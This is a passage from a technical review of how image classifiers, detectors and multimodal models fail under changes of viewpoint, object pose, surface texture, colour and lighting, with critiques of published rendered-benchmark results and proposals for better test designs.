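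The azimuths are harder to interpret because Qiu and Yuille do not state which one faces the front of their sofa. Of the complete columns, 180° has the lowest mean. In *Beyond PASCAL*, azimuth 0° faces the front of the object, so on that convention 180° would be the rare view from behind, and the low mean would support training bias. If Qiu and Yuille measured from a different starting direction, 180° could be the front, and the low mean would count against training bias.

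More training images may not fix the problem either. Pepik and colleagues added examples of the kinds their detector handled badly. Balancing the training set across object sizes improved results on small objects by only a couple of points, and extra examples of objects cut off by the image edge did not help when much of the object was missing. They did not try this with viewpoint, where the results may differ.

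A direct test would be to retrain the detector with added renders of sofas from 60° and see whether the scores in the bottom row recover. A second detector should be trained with the same number of extra renders from 30° for comparison, because any extra training images may raise every score a little. If only the first detector improves at 60°, a shortage of such views was probably an important part of the cause.

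### Running a better grid

The most useful improvement would be to test several sofas. Suppose the tester renders $K$ sofas from one viewpoint, with $n$ images of each, and wants the detection rate for sofas in general. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the rate between sofas and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between images of one sofa, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn}}.$$

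With a single sofa, the first term stays at $\sigma_b^2$ no matter how many images the tester renders. If $\sigma_b = 0.2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.4$ (invented values), a hundred images of one sofa give a standard error of 0.20, while ten images of each of ten sofas, also 100 images in total, give 0.07. Using the ten-sofa design in all 15 cells would take 1,500 images.

AP has no formula quite this simple, but resampling (the bootstrap) gives an interval for each cell. The tester draws ten sofas at random from the ten, allowing repeats, computes AP from the images of those sofas, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing whole sofas rather than single images matters because images of the same sofa tend to succeed or fail together. Using the same draw for every cell also gives an interval for the difference between two cells, which a claim about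 an interaction needs. With only ten sofas, these intervals will be somewhat too narrow.

Each cell should also list the number of training photographs taken from about that viewpoint, with azimuth measured from the same side of the sofa in the grid and the photographs. The annotations in *Beyond PASCAL* make this fairly easy for a detector trained on the 2012 photographs. If the detector was trained on the 2007 set, the tester would have to annotate those photographs or assume that the two years are alike. It also helps to record how many pixels the sofa covers, since this number may change with the angle and Pepik and colleagues found that detection depends strongly on it.

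The last improvement is to add viewpoints where the scores change quickly. The 30° steps in elevation don't show whether the score at azimuth 135° declines gradually or collapses at, say, 50°. Halving both steps everywhere would increase the grid from 15 cells to 45. The tester could instead add a camera position halfway between two neighbouring cells only if their scores differ by more than 0.3. Nine of the 20 neighbouring pairs in the sofa table do, so this takes nine new cells instead of 30. The tester should work out the uncertainty first, since otherwise some of the new cells will go to differences that are only noise. This method can also miss a narrow failure between two cells that both score well, so it makes sense to add a few viewpoints chosen at random.

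## Viewpoint failures in other objects and newer models

The sofa test covered one object, which stayed upright on the floor while the camera moved around it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 objects in every orientation, including upside down, and at random distances. A classifier that did well on ordinary views of these objects labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of the random poses. This was strong evidence that viewpoint failures affect many objects besides the sofa, but the figure is easy to misread and the models tested are now old.

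### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about a hundred 3D models from online marketplaces and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a jeep. The other ten were loosely grouped as street objects and included a traffic light, a park bench and a bald eagle. The main classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet.

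Before the main test, the team rendered each object upright from 36 ordinary views (12 directions at three distances). Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these images correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on the rendered images was high partly because the team had kept only objects that it already recognised with high confidence.

For the main test, Alcorn and colleagues described each pose with six numbers, three for the object's position and three for its rotation. Yaw turns the object around its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it sideways. They sampled each angle uniformly from the full circle and the distance uniformly from a wide range, and kept the object's centre inside the frame. They rendered a million random poses of each object under each of three lighting setups, against a plain grey background, for a total of three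 million images per object.

Inception-v3's accuracy varied a lot between objects. It classified the umbrella correctly in 49.88% of poses, the street sign in 26.32% and the motor scooter in 20.49%, but the school bus in only 3.48% and the jeep in 0.29%. The mean over the 30 objects is 7.1%, more than twice the median, because the model was much more accurate on a few objects than on the rest.

The classifier's wrong answers for the 30 objects included 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Even counting only confident errors, with a label probability above 0.7, the median object received 240 different wrong labels. The classifier was generally less confident when it was wrong, with a typical probability of 0.21 against 0.41 for correct answers, so a low probability is some warning of an error, though not a reliable one.

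### What the 3.09% figure measures

As with camera elevation earlier, the score depends on how the tester draws the poses. Pitch and roll together determine the tilt $t$, the angle between the object's upward direction and the vertical:

$$\cos t = \cos(\text{pitch}) \times \cos(\text{roll}).$$

If both angles are drawn evenly from the full circle, half of the poses tip the object by more than 90°, and only about 4.4% leave it within 30° of upright. A classifier that recognised an object at any distance in all of these nearly upright poses, but in no others, would score about 4.4%. Inception-v3 scored higher on 12 of the 30 objects.

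To see how little such a score reveals about everyday use, let $q$ be the share of ordinary poses in a test, $a_1$ the accuracy on them and $a_2$ the accuracy on all other poses. The overall accuracy is

$$A = q\,a_1 + (1 - q)\,a_2.$$

If $a_1 = 0.83$, as in the ordinary views, and we pessimistically assume $a_2 = 0$, the classifier scores 3.7% with $q = 0.044$. It scores 79% if 95% of the images it receives in use show ordinary poses. Both figures are valid, but anyone estimating how often Inception-v3 would mislabel a photograph of a bus needs the second, because it is based on everyday poses.

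Distance has a similar effect. Alcorn and colleagues do not state the camera's position in the main test, but with a second renderer they placed the object 2 to 30 units away, a range as long as the main test's. If the main test used the same distances, half of the poses put the object more than 16 units away, where it looks less than an eighth as wide as it does at 2. Few people would photograph a bus that way, and the correct answers clustered at the closer distances. Doubling the range would probably have lowered the 3.09% accuracy further without any change in the classifier. The paper's claim that networks misclassify "97% of their pose space" is therefore hard to interpret, because the testers chose the size of that space.

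Small images cannot be the whole explanation. In a supplementary test, Alcorn and colleagues put five balls in the same random poses. Rotation hardly changes how a ball looks, so this mostly tested distance and position. Inception-v3 correctly labelled about 95% of the images of three soccer balls. For a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, it labelled just over half correctly, and many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball". The gap between 95% and 3% suggests that rotation causes a large part of the failure, although a soccer ball's bold pattern may stay clearer in small images than a truck's details do.

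Strict scoring may also lower the measured accuracy for vehicles. The eight objects with accuracy below 1% are all road vehicles, which ImageNet divides into many narrow classes, so a classifier that calls a minivan a minibus is marked wrong. Alcorn and colleagues do not report how many errors were of this kind.

The comparison between 83% and 3% is also imperfect, because the ordinary views used a white background, different lighting and, apparently, the second renderer. These differences are unlikely to explain an 80-point drop, but rendering both sets of poses in the same set-up would have isolated the effect of pose.

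The 3.09% figure shows that Inception-v3 had learnt to recognise most of these objects only in a small range of poses, but it is not an estimate of everyday error. Alcorn and colleagues argue that this matters for self-driving cars, which will occasionally meet an overturned bus or one that is much too close. That seems right to me only in that misclassifying a rare pose can cause harm. How much harm depends on how often such poses occur and what the car does next.

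### How small a change causes an error

Alcorn and colleagues also measured how far an object has to move before the classifier mislabels it. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They then tried 100 random values for one of the pose's six numbers, kept the other five fixed and recorded the smallest change that produced an error.

| Number changed | Share of new values that caused an error (%) | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
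|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42 | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69 | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83 | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81 | 9.17° |

Yaw impaired classification less than pitch or roll, as expected for a classifier trained on photographs. People photograph buses from the front, side and back, but the buses are nearly always upright.

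The rotations of 8° to 10° in the paper's summary are medians, taken over the starting poses and then over the objects, so even smaller turns caused many of the errors. The summary's phrase "as small as" makes them sound like minimums.

The starting poses also limit what the table can show. They came from the random poses, where correct answers were rare, and some were probably classified correctly by chance, with errors at nearby poses. A bus seen from the front at a normal distance may well tolerate more than 8° of tilt. Repeating the measurement from the 36 ordinary views would test this.

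Models newer than Inception-v3 are also sensitive to small shifts. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (Lilova, Bibo and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Shifman and Weiss in which moving the image by a single pixel changed the predictions of models such as CLIP and DINOv2 in up to 40% of cases.

### Other models, other lights and real photographs

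To test whether classifiers share failures such as mislabelling an overturned bus, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 images of each object that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled and gave them to two other ImageNet classifiers. For the median object, AlexNet mislabelled 99.9% of the images and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%.

These figures need a baseline before they can be strong evidence that errors carry over from one model to another. In a separate experiment, AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of ordinary random poses of the same 30 objects, so choosing images that had fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference to AlexNet's error rate. The models' wrong labels also usually differed from Inception-v3's. AlexNet gave the same wrong label in 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

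The test on YOLOv3 is more informative because it includes a comparison. YOLOv3 is a detector trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 object classes. On the 13 objects that it identified well in ordinary views, it was right in 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently labelled correctly and 24.50% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. The two models tend to fail in the same poses, perhaps partly because both struggle with small objects.

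YOLOv3's labels for the larger vehicles were less strict, simply "bus", "car" or "truck", yet it was right in only 0.3% to 17% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3. Confusion between similar vehicles can't explain most of those errors.

Alcorn and colleagues compared bright, medium and dark versions of the random poses. The median gap in accuracy between an object's best and worst light was 2.29 percentage points. They correctly conclude that accuracy stays low in all three, but 2.29 points is large relative to the median accuracy of 3.09%. Better light therefore does not make the classifier accurate in odd poses, but this comparison cannot establish how much light matters in ordinary ones.

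The researchers also compared ways of searching for a pose that produces a particular wrong label, such as one that makes the classifier label a bus as an accordion. One method tried random poses at promising distances. Another nudged each number describing the pose up and down, rendered the results and moved in the direction that raised the probability of the target label. After 100 steps, random search had reached the target in a median of 78% of runs, and the nudging method in a median of 92%.

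The comparison gives the nudging method an advantage, however, because each step took about 18 renders, against one for random search. The method adjusted nine numbers, including two for each angle. With equal numbers of renders, the gap might shrink or disappear. A third method used a renderer that calculates the best direction itself. It reached the target in only 32% of runs, although differences between the renderers make that figure hard to compare. No search method is needed to find just any error, because for most of these objects almost every random pose produces one.

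Finally, the team looked for the same failures in real images. They collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and posed their 3D models to match. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, Inception-v3 also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders. When the photograph looked ordinary, Inception-v3 labelled about 45% of the renders correctly, so those photographs must have been difficult for some reason that the renders did not reproduce. Random poses fail about as often as the unusual ones, so the 98.3% is less impressive than it looks. But the photographs show that such errors occur with real objects, as do videos of a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella filmed from strange angles.

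### Round objects, drills and the inside of a mug

The contrast between balls and trucks also appears in 3DB. Leclerc and colleagues rendered their objects in many orientations, sizes and backgrounds and grouped ResNet-18's results by orientation. Accuracy on round objects, such as the tennis ball and baseball, changed little as they turned. Accuracy on uneven objects, such as the drill, varied widely and fell when the object faced a different way or tilted. Two teams found this contrast with different classifiers, objects and renderers, so it is probably not specific to either set-up.

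3DB can also show which parts of an object are associated with failure. The renderer records which point on the object's surface each pixel shows, so Leclerc and colleagues calculated accuracy over all images in which a given part was visible and coloured the 3D model by accuracy. For the mug, accuracy was higher when the bottom rim was visible and lower when the inside was.

A map like this only shows a correlation, because the camera sees the inside of a mug only from above, where it also sees less of the handle and sides. Leclerc and colleagues guessed that the missing coffee caused the errors, since mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain some. They used only viewpoints that showed the inside and filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. ResNet-18 gave the same label for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug"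 when the mug held coffee, and became more likely to predict "bucket" as the share of water rose.

This is a good example of following up a viewpoint failure by changing something other than the viewpoint. It supports the idea that the mug's contents matter, but doesn't show that they explain the whole drop. It also involves only one mug, perhaps the one that did badly in the acceptance check, so some of the changes may have been from one wrong label to another.

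### Newer models on unstable views

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied nine general-purpose image models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The team called a view unstable if a slight camera movement caused a large change in the features, the list of numbers that a model computes from an image. For a view $v$ with neighbouring views $N(v)$, they calculated

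$$\text{instability}(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} d\big(f(v), f(u)\big),$$

where $f(v)$ is the list of features and $d$ measures how far two lists point in different directions. They marked roughly the top 3% of views as unstable for each model.

They did this on two datasets, ABO and CO3D. ABO contains 3D models of 8,200 household products, each rendered every 5° around the object from varying heights. CO3D contains frames from real videos of about 19,000 objects. They then used automatic grouping to split the unstable views into two kinds. Accidental views hide the object's shape, as when a painting is viewed exactly edge-on. The rest seemed to be views rare in training photographs, such as a mattress seen from the front.

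Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. They used CLIP for zero-shot classification, from the class names alone. For all nine models, they also trained a final layer on labelled images from the same dataset and tested it on other objects. Some of the results were as follows:

| Model and test | Stable views (%) | Rare views (%) | Accidental views (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP from class names, ABO, correct label in top five | 68.7 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
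| CLIP from class names, CO3D | 78.6 | 68.5 | 48.4 |
| CLIP with trained layer, ABO | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 |
| DINOv2 with trained layer, ABO | 95.3 | 76.4 | 72.2 |
| ConvNeXt with trained layer, ABO | 99.1 | 88.4 | 79.3 |
| DINOv2 with trained layer, CO3D | 98.9 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| SigLIP with trained layer, CO3D | 99.9 | 99.1 | 81.2 |

Across the nine models with a trained layer, accuracy fell by 4 to 19 points on rare views of the ABO products and by 18 to 28 points on accidental views. These losses are substantial but far smaller than Inception-v3's near-total failure in random poses. SigLIP lost less than one point on the rare views in CO3D.

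The design makes the newer models look better than they would in Alcorn's test, partly because the products stayed upright and reasonably large in the frame. The trained layers also learned from renders of other products from all sides, so their scores measure how much information the features contain about the object, not how well a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs would perform. CLIP's results from class names are closer to a measure of that performance, and they are much worse on ABO.

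The drops are also hard to attribute to viewpoint alone. Unlike a side table, a painting has edge-on views, so the stable and unstable groups contain different mixtures of objects. Comparing stable and unstable views of the same object would remove this problem. In CO3D, some unstable frames were also blurred or partly blocked. The rows for different models are not directly comparable, because each model had its own set of unstable views, and the sets of rare views hardly overlapped (an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1). Failures on accidental views are also hard to interpret, because a person might not recognise the object either.

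In a small test from the same study, Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model that uses CLIP to process images, to describe the ABO renders. It described a dresser as a book from an accidental view and mistook a mattress for a computer from a rare view. They scored the descriptions by comparing them with ones that LLaVA-1.5 wrote after being given the correct label. Descriptions of stable views matched noticeably better than those of accidental views.

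### Moving the camera by up to 90 degrees

Lilova and colleagues tested more recent models, including DINOv3 and SigLIP2, on real photographs of objects in 15 classes, such as sofas, toilets and toy dragons. The task was segmentation, which means assigning each pixel to an object. They stored the features of small image patches with the correct labels, then labelled each patch of a new photograph by finding the most similar stored patches. They did not train the models further.

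In the easy version, the stored photographs came from four camera angles, and the new ones came from angles halfway between them. In the extreme version, the stored photographs all came from one angle, and the new ones came from angles 15° to 90° away. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Easy | Extreme | Relative loss (%) |
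|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31 |

The strongest models' scores fell little as the camera moved, and most fell gradually. Lilova and colleagues defined a breaking point as a relative drop of at least 10% from one 15° step to the next. Only TIPS had one, between 15° and 30°.

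They suggest that models trained on images alone, such as the DINO family, handle new viewpoints better than models trained with text. Their table only partly supports this, because CLIP, which was trained with text, beats the original DINO in the extreme version. Seven models are also too few to isolate the effect of the training method, since they differ in training set size and in many other ways. These scores can't be compared with classification accuracy, because a model can match patches of a sofa across viewpoints without being able to name the sofa.

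Together with the ObjectNet scores reported earlier, these results suggest that models have improved considerably, and that strong recent ones cope fairly well when the camera moves around an upright object or when a household object lies on its side. There is much less evidence about overturned vehicles, steep tilts combined with small size, and views that hide most of an object's shape. Neither Michalkiewicz and colleagues nor Lilova and colleagues repeated the random poses of 2018 or tested the leading multimodal models of 2026. Running those 30 objects through a current model, with separate scores for upright and overturned poses, would be an easy and useful experiment.

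### Training on unusual views

Alcorn and colleagues tried to fix these failures in AlexNet by adding the missing views to its training data. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 confidently misclassified renders and added 1,300 of them to the ImageNet training set, as 30 extra classes. They then tested the retrained network on new random poses of the same 30 objects and on seven unseen objects from the same classes.

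| Test objects | Error before retraining (%) | Error after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 objects used in retraining | 99.67 | 6.7 |
| Seven new objects from the same classes | 99.81 | 89.2 |

The network learnt the 30 objects almost perfectly but improved by only about 11 points on the new ones. However, confident errors on the new objects fell from 48.2% to 33.3% of the images.

This is weak evidence that retraining cannot work, because the experiment made it easy for the network to learn shortcuts. The added images showed one 3D model per class, so the network could learn the paintwork of a particular bus instead of the shape of buses in general. These images also all had the same grey background, which the network could have used to tell them apart from ImageNet's photographs, as Alcorn and colleagues point out. They thought many more 3D models might help but had no suitable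 collection to test this. The larger libraries described earlier make such a test more practical now.

Viewpoint-adversarial training alternates between searching for camera positions that the current model handles badly and training the model on images from those positions. The search has to continue throughout training because the difficult positions change as the model learns. Lilova and colleagues report that adversarial training by Ruan, Dong and colleagues in 2023 reduced recognition models' sensitivity to viewpoint more than ordinary rotation of the training images does.

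The same group followed this with *Omniview-Tuning* (2024), which further trains models that link images and text. According to Michalkiewicz and colleagues, it found that CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, have trouble with viewpoints that are rare in their training data. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested publicly released models without such tuning, so the losses in their tables are not evidence against the method.

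A newer approach uses generated pictures instead of 3D renders. In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) used one model to write questions, answers and image descriptions, another to generate the images, and a third to reject images that did not match the answer. This produced 10,000 examples, 1,000 for each of ten visual skills. One skill is viewpoint, with questions such as whether a photo shows a statue from above.

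Training on all ten skills raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small multimodal model, from 66.0% to 76.5% on a benchmark of questions about depth and 3D layout. MiMo-VL-7B's score rose from 72.3% to 83.7%, while Llama-3.2-11B gained less than one point. Zhou and colleagues kept Llama's language part fixed during training, which may explain some of the difference.

Zhou and colleagues also trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on one skill at a time. The copy trained only on viewpoint scored 73.4% on the 3D benchmark, and the copy trained only on colour and appearance scored 73.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from practice with this kind of question rather than from seeing particular viewpoints. The benchmarks also don't test whether the model can recognise objects from odd angles, so the study can't show whether the training would help it recognise an overturned bus.

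Generated images do not always match their prompts, and one possible mismatch is the direction an object faces. In an audit of 140 generated images, an automatic check rejected 40, and 99 of the 100 that passed were correct. Published examples of mistakes include a sailboat pointing the wrong way and a shopping cart facing the wrong corner.

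## Changing colour, surface and lighting

A tester can also keep the object and camera in place and change only how the object looks, by repainting it, covering it in a different material or adjusting the lamp. Rendered experiments provide strong evidence that one older classifier relies on surface pattern, mixed evidence about the effect of the light's strength, and very little evidence about the effect of colour alone.

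### Why a red sofa can look like a white one

The colour of a pixel depends on both the surface and the light that reaches it. Graphics programs usually describe a surface's colour by its reflectance, the share of incoming light that it sends back, with separate numbers for red, green and blue. For a matte surface facing the lamp, the pixel value in each colour channel $k$ is roughly

$$I_k = \rho_k L_k,$$

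where $\rho_k$ is the reflectance and $L_k$ the strength of the light. Take a red sofa and a white sofa, and light each with a white lamp and then a red one:

| | Red sofa, reflectance (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | White sofa, reflectance (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| White light (1, 1, 1) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
| Red light (1, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.8, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) |

The red sofa in white light and the white sofa in red light have identical pixel values. The strength of the light creates the same ambiguity, since a grey sofa with reflectance 0.4 looks the same as the white one does under a lamp half as strong.

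Other objects in the room usually reveal whether the sofa or the lamp is red. A wall with reflectance 0.9 in every channel looks white behind a red sofa in white light, but a red lamp makes both the wall and a white sofa look red. Highlights also help, because on most plastics and fabrics they take the colour of the lamp. Both clues disappear if the tester renders a matte object against a backdrop that the lamp does not light.

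A renderer stores a sofa's reflectance and a lamp's colour as separate settings, so there is no ambiguity about which one the tester has changed. With two sofa colours and two lamp colours, the tester can render all four combinations and see whether the classifier's label changes with the sofa, the lamp or only some combination of the two. The separation is slightly imperfect. A red sofa reflects some red light onto the floor, so repainting it also changes a few pixels around it. Automatic white balance, if the software applies it, can cancel part of a change in lamp colour.

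Pattern is how reflectance varies across a surface, as with stripes or spots. Material determines how the surface scatters light, so velvet and chrome look different even in the same grey. In graphics, a texture is usually an image wrapped around the object that contains both colour and pattern, so an experiment that swaps textures changes both.

### Colour on its own

Qiu and Yuille published pictures of their virtual living room with the sofa in different colours, but they scored the detector only by viewpoint. Their results therefore can't show whether it would have missed a red sofa more often than a white one.

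*PUG* includes a test in which each image shows one blue animal and one red animal, and the model has to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. Ten models that link images and text, including several versions of CLIP, chose correctly in 51.7% to 57.3% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

This result is about matching colours to animals, since a model that recognised the elephant, the camel and both colours, but did not link each colour to the right animal, would also score 50%. The weakness extends beyond colour. The same models scored 49.9% to 57.3% when the animals had grass and stone surfaces, and most were close to chance when asked whether a single animal was on the left or the right.

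*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing whether colour affects object recognition. It describes 3D objects rendered in each of 957 colours, under several kinds of lighting and in several scenes, but the models had to name the colour rather than the object. One of them, Qwen2.5, used common colour names 55% of the time for flat colour samples and 90% of the time for objects, so the object evidently affects how the model describes its colour.

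There is therefore little evidence on colour alone, and there seems to be no good published figure for how much accuracy a classifier loses when only an object's colour changes. Testing whether the models correctly identify the object in the 957-colour renders would provide one.

That test is best run on objects that come in many colours, such as sofas and cars. A lemon painted green may look like a lime to people too, which puts it outside the allowed settings. Colours also differ in brightness. By the standard formula for screens, which weights red, green and blue by about 0.21, 0.72 and 0.07, pure yellow is about 13 times as bright as pure blue. If a classifier recognises a yellow car but not a blue one, it may be failing because the blue car is dark. Matching the brightness of the paints would rule out that explanation.

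### Animal skins on everyday objects

In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) tested CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, on a photograph of a leopard-print sofa. The network classified it as class 290, which is jaguar in ImageNet's usual numbering. Khurshudov argued that spots are an easy way to tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart, and that the training photographs contain too few spotted sofas to penalise a classifier for relying on spots.

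This example is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it rests on one photograph, with no picture of the same sofa in plain fabric for comparison. Khurshudov also tried several commercial services, but for at least one of them he turned the sofa by 90 degrees, so the effect of the pattern can't be separated from the effect of orientation.

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues studied the effect more systematically. They used image-processing software to combine the shape from one picture with the texture from another. People usually named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet usually named the texture. But the combined images looked unnatural, so the networks might have behaved differently on realistic ones.

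Leclerc and colleagues repeated the test with rendered objects. They covered eight 3D models in seven animal skins (cow, crocodile, elephant, leopard, snake, tiger and zebra), making 56 combinations such as a zebra-striped teapot. They rendered these in many poses in a virtual studio and gave the images to ResNet-18. On images that the classifier had labelled correctly with the original surface, the new skins cut accuracy by 90–95%, and all seven had about the same effect.

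The wrong labels matched the skin more often than the shape. The main exception was the pitcher, whose most common label was "vase". Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape.

The test used only images that the classifier had got right, so some of the loss would probably have occurred with any new surface, even an ordinary glaze on a teapot. This effect is too small to explain the full 90% loss, but testing a harmless repaint would have provided a useful baseline.

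The experiment also can't separate pattern from colour. A zebra-striped lemon has gained stripes, but it has also lost its yellow. Elephant skin is mostly plain grey and did about as much damage as leopard spots, so losing the original surface may matter as much as gaining a misleading one. Four versions of the lemon would help to separate the effects:

| | Plain | Striped |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | original lemon | yellow with darker yellow stripes |
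| Grey | plain grey | grey with darker grey stripes |

If the plain grey lemon fails as often as the striped grey one, the lost colour is enough to explain the failure. If the yellow striped lemon also fails, the stripes cause failures even when the colour is right.

*PUG* gives some support to Khurshudov's explanation, which is based on training data. In one experiment, its researchers trained ResNet-50 to recognise 70 rendered animals while holding back some of the surfaces, which included grass, sky and asphalt. The network did better on the held-back surfaces when the training images showed at least ten of the animals in every surface. This suggests that a classifier can learn from some objects that surface is an unreliable guide, and apply this to others.

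### Coffee, milk and water

In *3DB*'s mug experiment, described earlier, ResNet-18 kept the same label for every mixture of liquids at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Adding milk to the coffee made the model more likely to predict "cup" or "pill bottle", though "cup" is hardly a wrong label for a mug.

The 20.7% figure also depends on how many mixtures the testers tried. Suppose each extra mixture has an independent 10% chance of changing the label. With $n$ mixtures, the label stays the same throughout at a share of viewpoints equal to

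$$0.9^{\,n-1},$$

which is 66% for five mixtures and 23% for fifteen. The classifier is equally sensitive in both cases. The share of pairs of mixtures that receive different labels would be easier to compare between studies, because it does not fall or rise just because the tester adds more mixtures of the same kind.

Leclerc and colleagues report that one author went from the hypothesis to these results in less than a day. At that speed, a tester who notices an odd failure can check several possible causes before settling on one.

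### Do newer models still follow the pattern?

ResNet-18's design dates from 2015, so its results can't show whether models released in 2025 and 2026 still rely more on pattern than on shape. *PUG* has somewhat newer evidence from eleven models, including DINOv2 and three versions of CLIP. They scored between 23.4% and 42.9% on images in which only the object's texture changed. *PUG* gives no score for unchanged renders, but the images in which only size changed offer a rough substitute. Every model scored lower with new textures than with new sizes, by 3.5 to 13.9 points.

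So surface changes probably still harmed models available in 2023, though much less than the animal skins harmed ResNet-18. The two losses are not directly comparable, because Leclerc and colleagues started from images the classifier had got right. *PUG*'s scores also don't show whether the models had pattern bias, meaning that their wrong answers matched the new texture. The rendered evidence described here does not settle the question for the models of 2025 and 2026.

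Running the 56 animal-skin objects through a current model would be a cheap way to answer it. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that name the object's shape and $n_p$ the number that name the animal, the usual summary is

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_p}.$$

A multimodal model might reply "a teapot with zebra stripes", which correctly names both the shape and the texture. The tester should count such answers as shape, or ask for the type of object. Reporting how many answers name neither would also help, since the formula leaves them out.

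*Do large language vision models understand 3D shapes?* (2024) describes another test design that would suit these models. The model must match a reference object to the panel that shows the same shape in a different material, with the orientation and lighting unchanged. The task does not require naming the object, so the tester can use shapes that have no name. But the outline also stays the same, so a model could pass by comparing outlines rather than 3D shapes.

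### How much the light matters

*PUG* and *MAPS* seem to disagree about how much lighting matters. In *PUG*, light intensity was the variable on which every model scored lowest, with accuracy between 3.3% and 19.1% on images that varied only in that respect. In *MAPS*, the lighting variables mattered less than the main camera variables.

*PUG*'s low scores may come partly from scenes in which people couldn't see much either. One version of CLIP scored 42.2% when only size changed. If it had done equally well at one of the seven light levels and failed completely at the other six, it would have scored about 6%, assuming equal numbers of images at each level. Its actual score on the lighting images was 3.3%. Either none of the seven levels was easy for this model, or the lighting images were harder in some other way. Without a score from people on the same images, it's hard to know how much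 of the poor result is due to the model.

Galella and colleagues tested 20 ImageNet classifiers on objects from 100 classes. For each image, they recorded the margin, which is the raw score for the correct class minus the highest raw score for any other class. A positive margin means the label is correct. For each pair of classifier and object, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the nine scene variables. Camera distance had the largest effect. Camera roll, camera elevation and background saturation also had considerable effects, while the lamp's power, elevation and azimuth had smaller ones.

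These rankings depend on the ranges the tester chose, because a variable usually has more effect when it covers a wider range. Here the camera distance varied eightfold and the lamp's power tenfold. Extending the lamp's range towards darkness would probably have moved its power up the ranking.

A linear regression also tends to miss the effect of the lamp's direction. A lamp behind the object leaves the side facing the camera dark, but which lamp positions are "behind" depends on where the camera is. If $a_L$ and $a_C$ are the azimuths of the lamp and the camera, the relevant quantity is something like

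$$\cos(a_L - a_C) = \cos a_L \cos a_C + \sin a_L \sin a_C.$$

Both terms are products, so this is a pure interaction. When results are averaged over all camera positions, the lamp's azimuth seems to make no difference, even if the classifier fails on every backlit object. Galella and colleagues also fitted a regression with pairwise terms, which can represent this effect, but the result they emphasise is that very high and very low camera positions are disproportionately harmful.

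Their data also show that classifiers with similar overall accuracy can differ in their sensitivity to light. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (69.8%) and similar accuracy on the *MAPS* scenes, but differ markedly in their sensitivity to lamp power and background saturation.

Neither test varied the colour of the light, nor did the brightness check by Alcorn and colleagues, so the case of the white sofa under a red lamp remains largely untested.

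### Finding a person at night

*SynDORBench* tests multimodal models in poor visibility. Each image shows one person outdoors, in a desert, in a field or on a wharf, at 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated security camera. The camera views the person from eight directions and four elevations. The main task is to answer 1 if a person is visible and 0 if not.

The benchmark covers 16 open models, GPT-4o-mini and YOLO11x, a conventional detector. It reports accuracy by day (morning, noon and evening combined), at midnight, and on midnight images that software has brightened and cleaned up to imitate night vision. For the two night conditions it also reports macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right with the share of such cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages the scores for "visible" and "not visible". Some results, averaged over the three distances,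 were as follows:

| Model | Day accuracy (%) | Night accuracy (%) | Night macro-F1 | Night-vision accuracy (%) | Night-vision macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 99.5 | 77.0 | 0.69 | 85.8 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0 | 86.3 | 0.52 | 86.9 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 0.71 | 74.7 | 0.67 |
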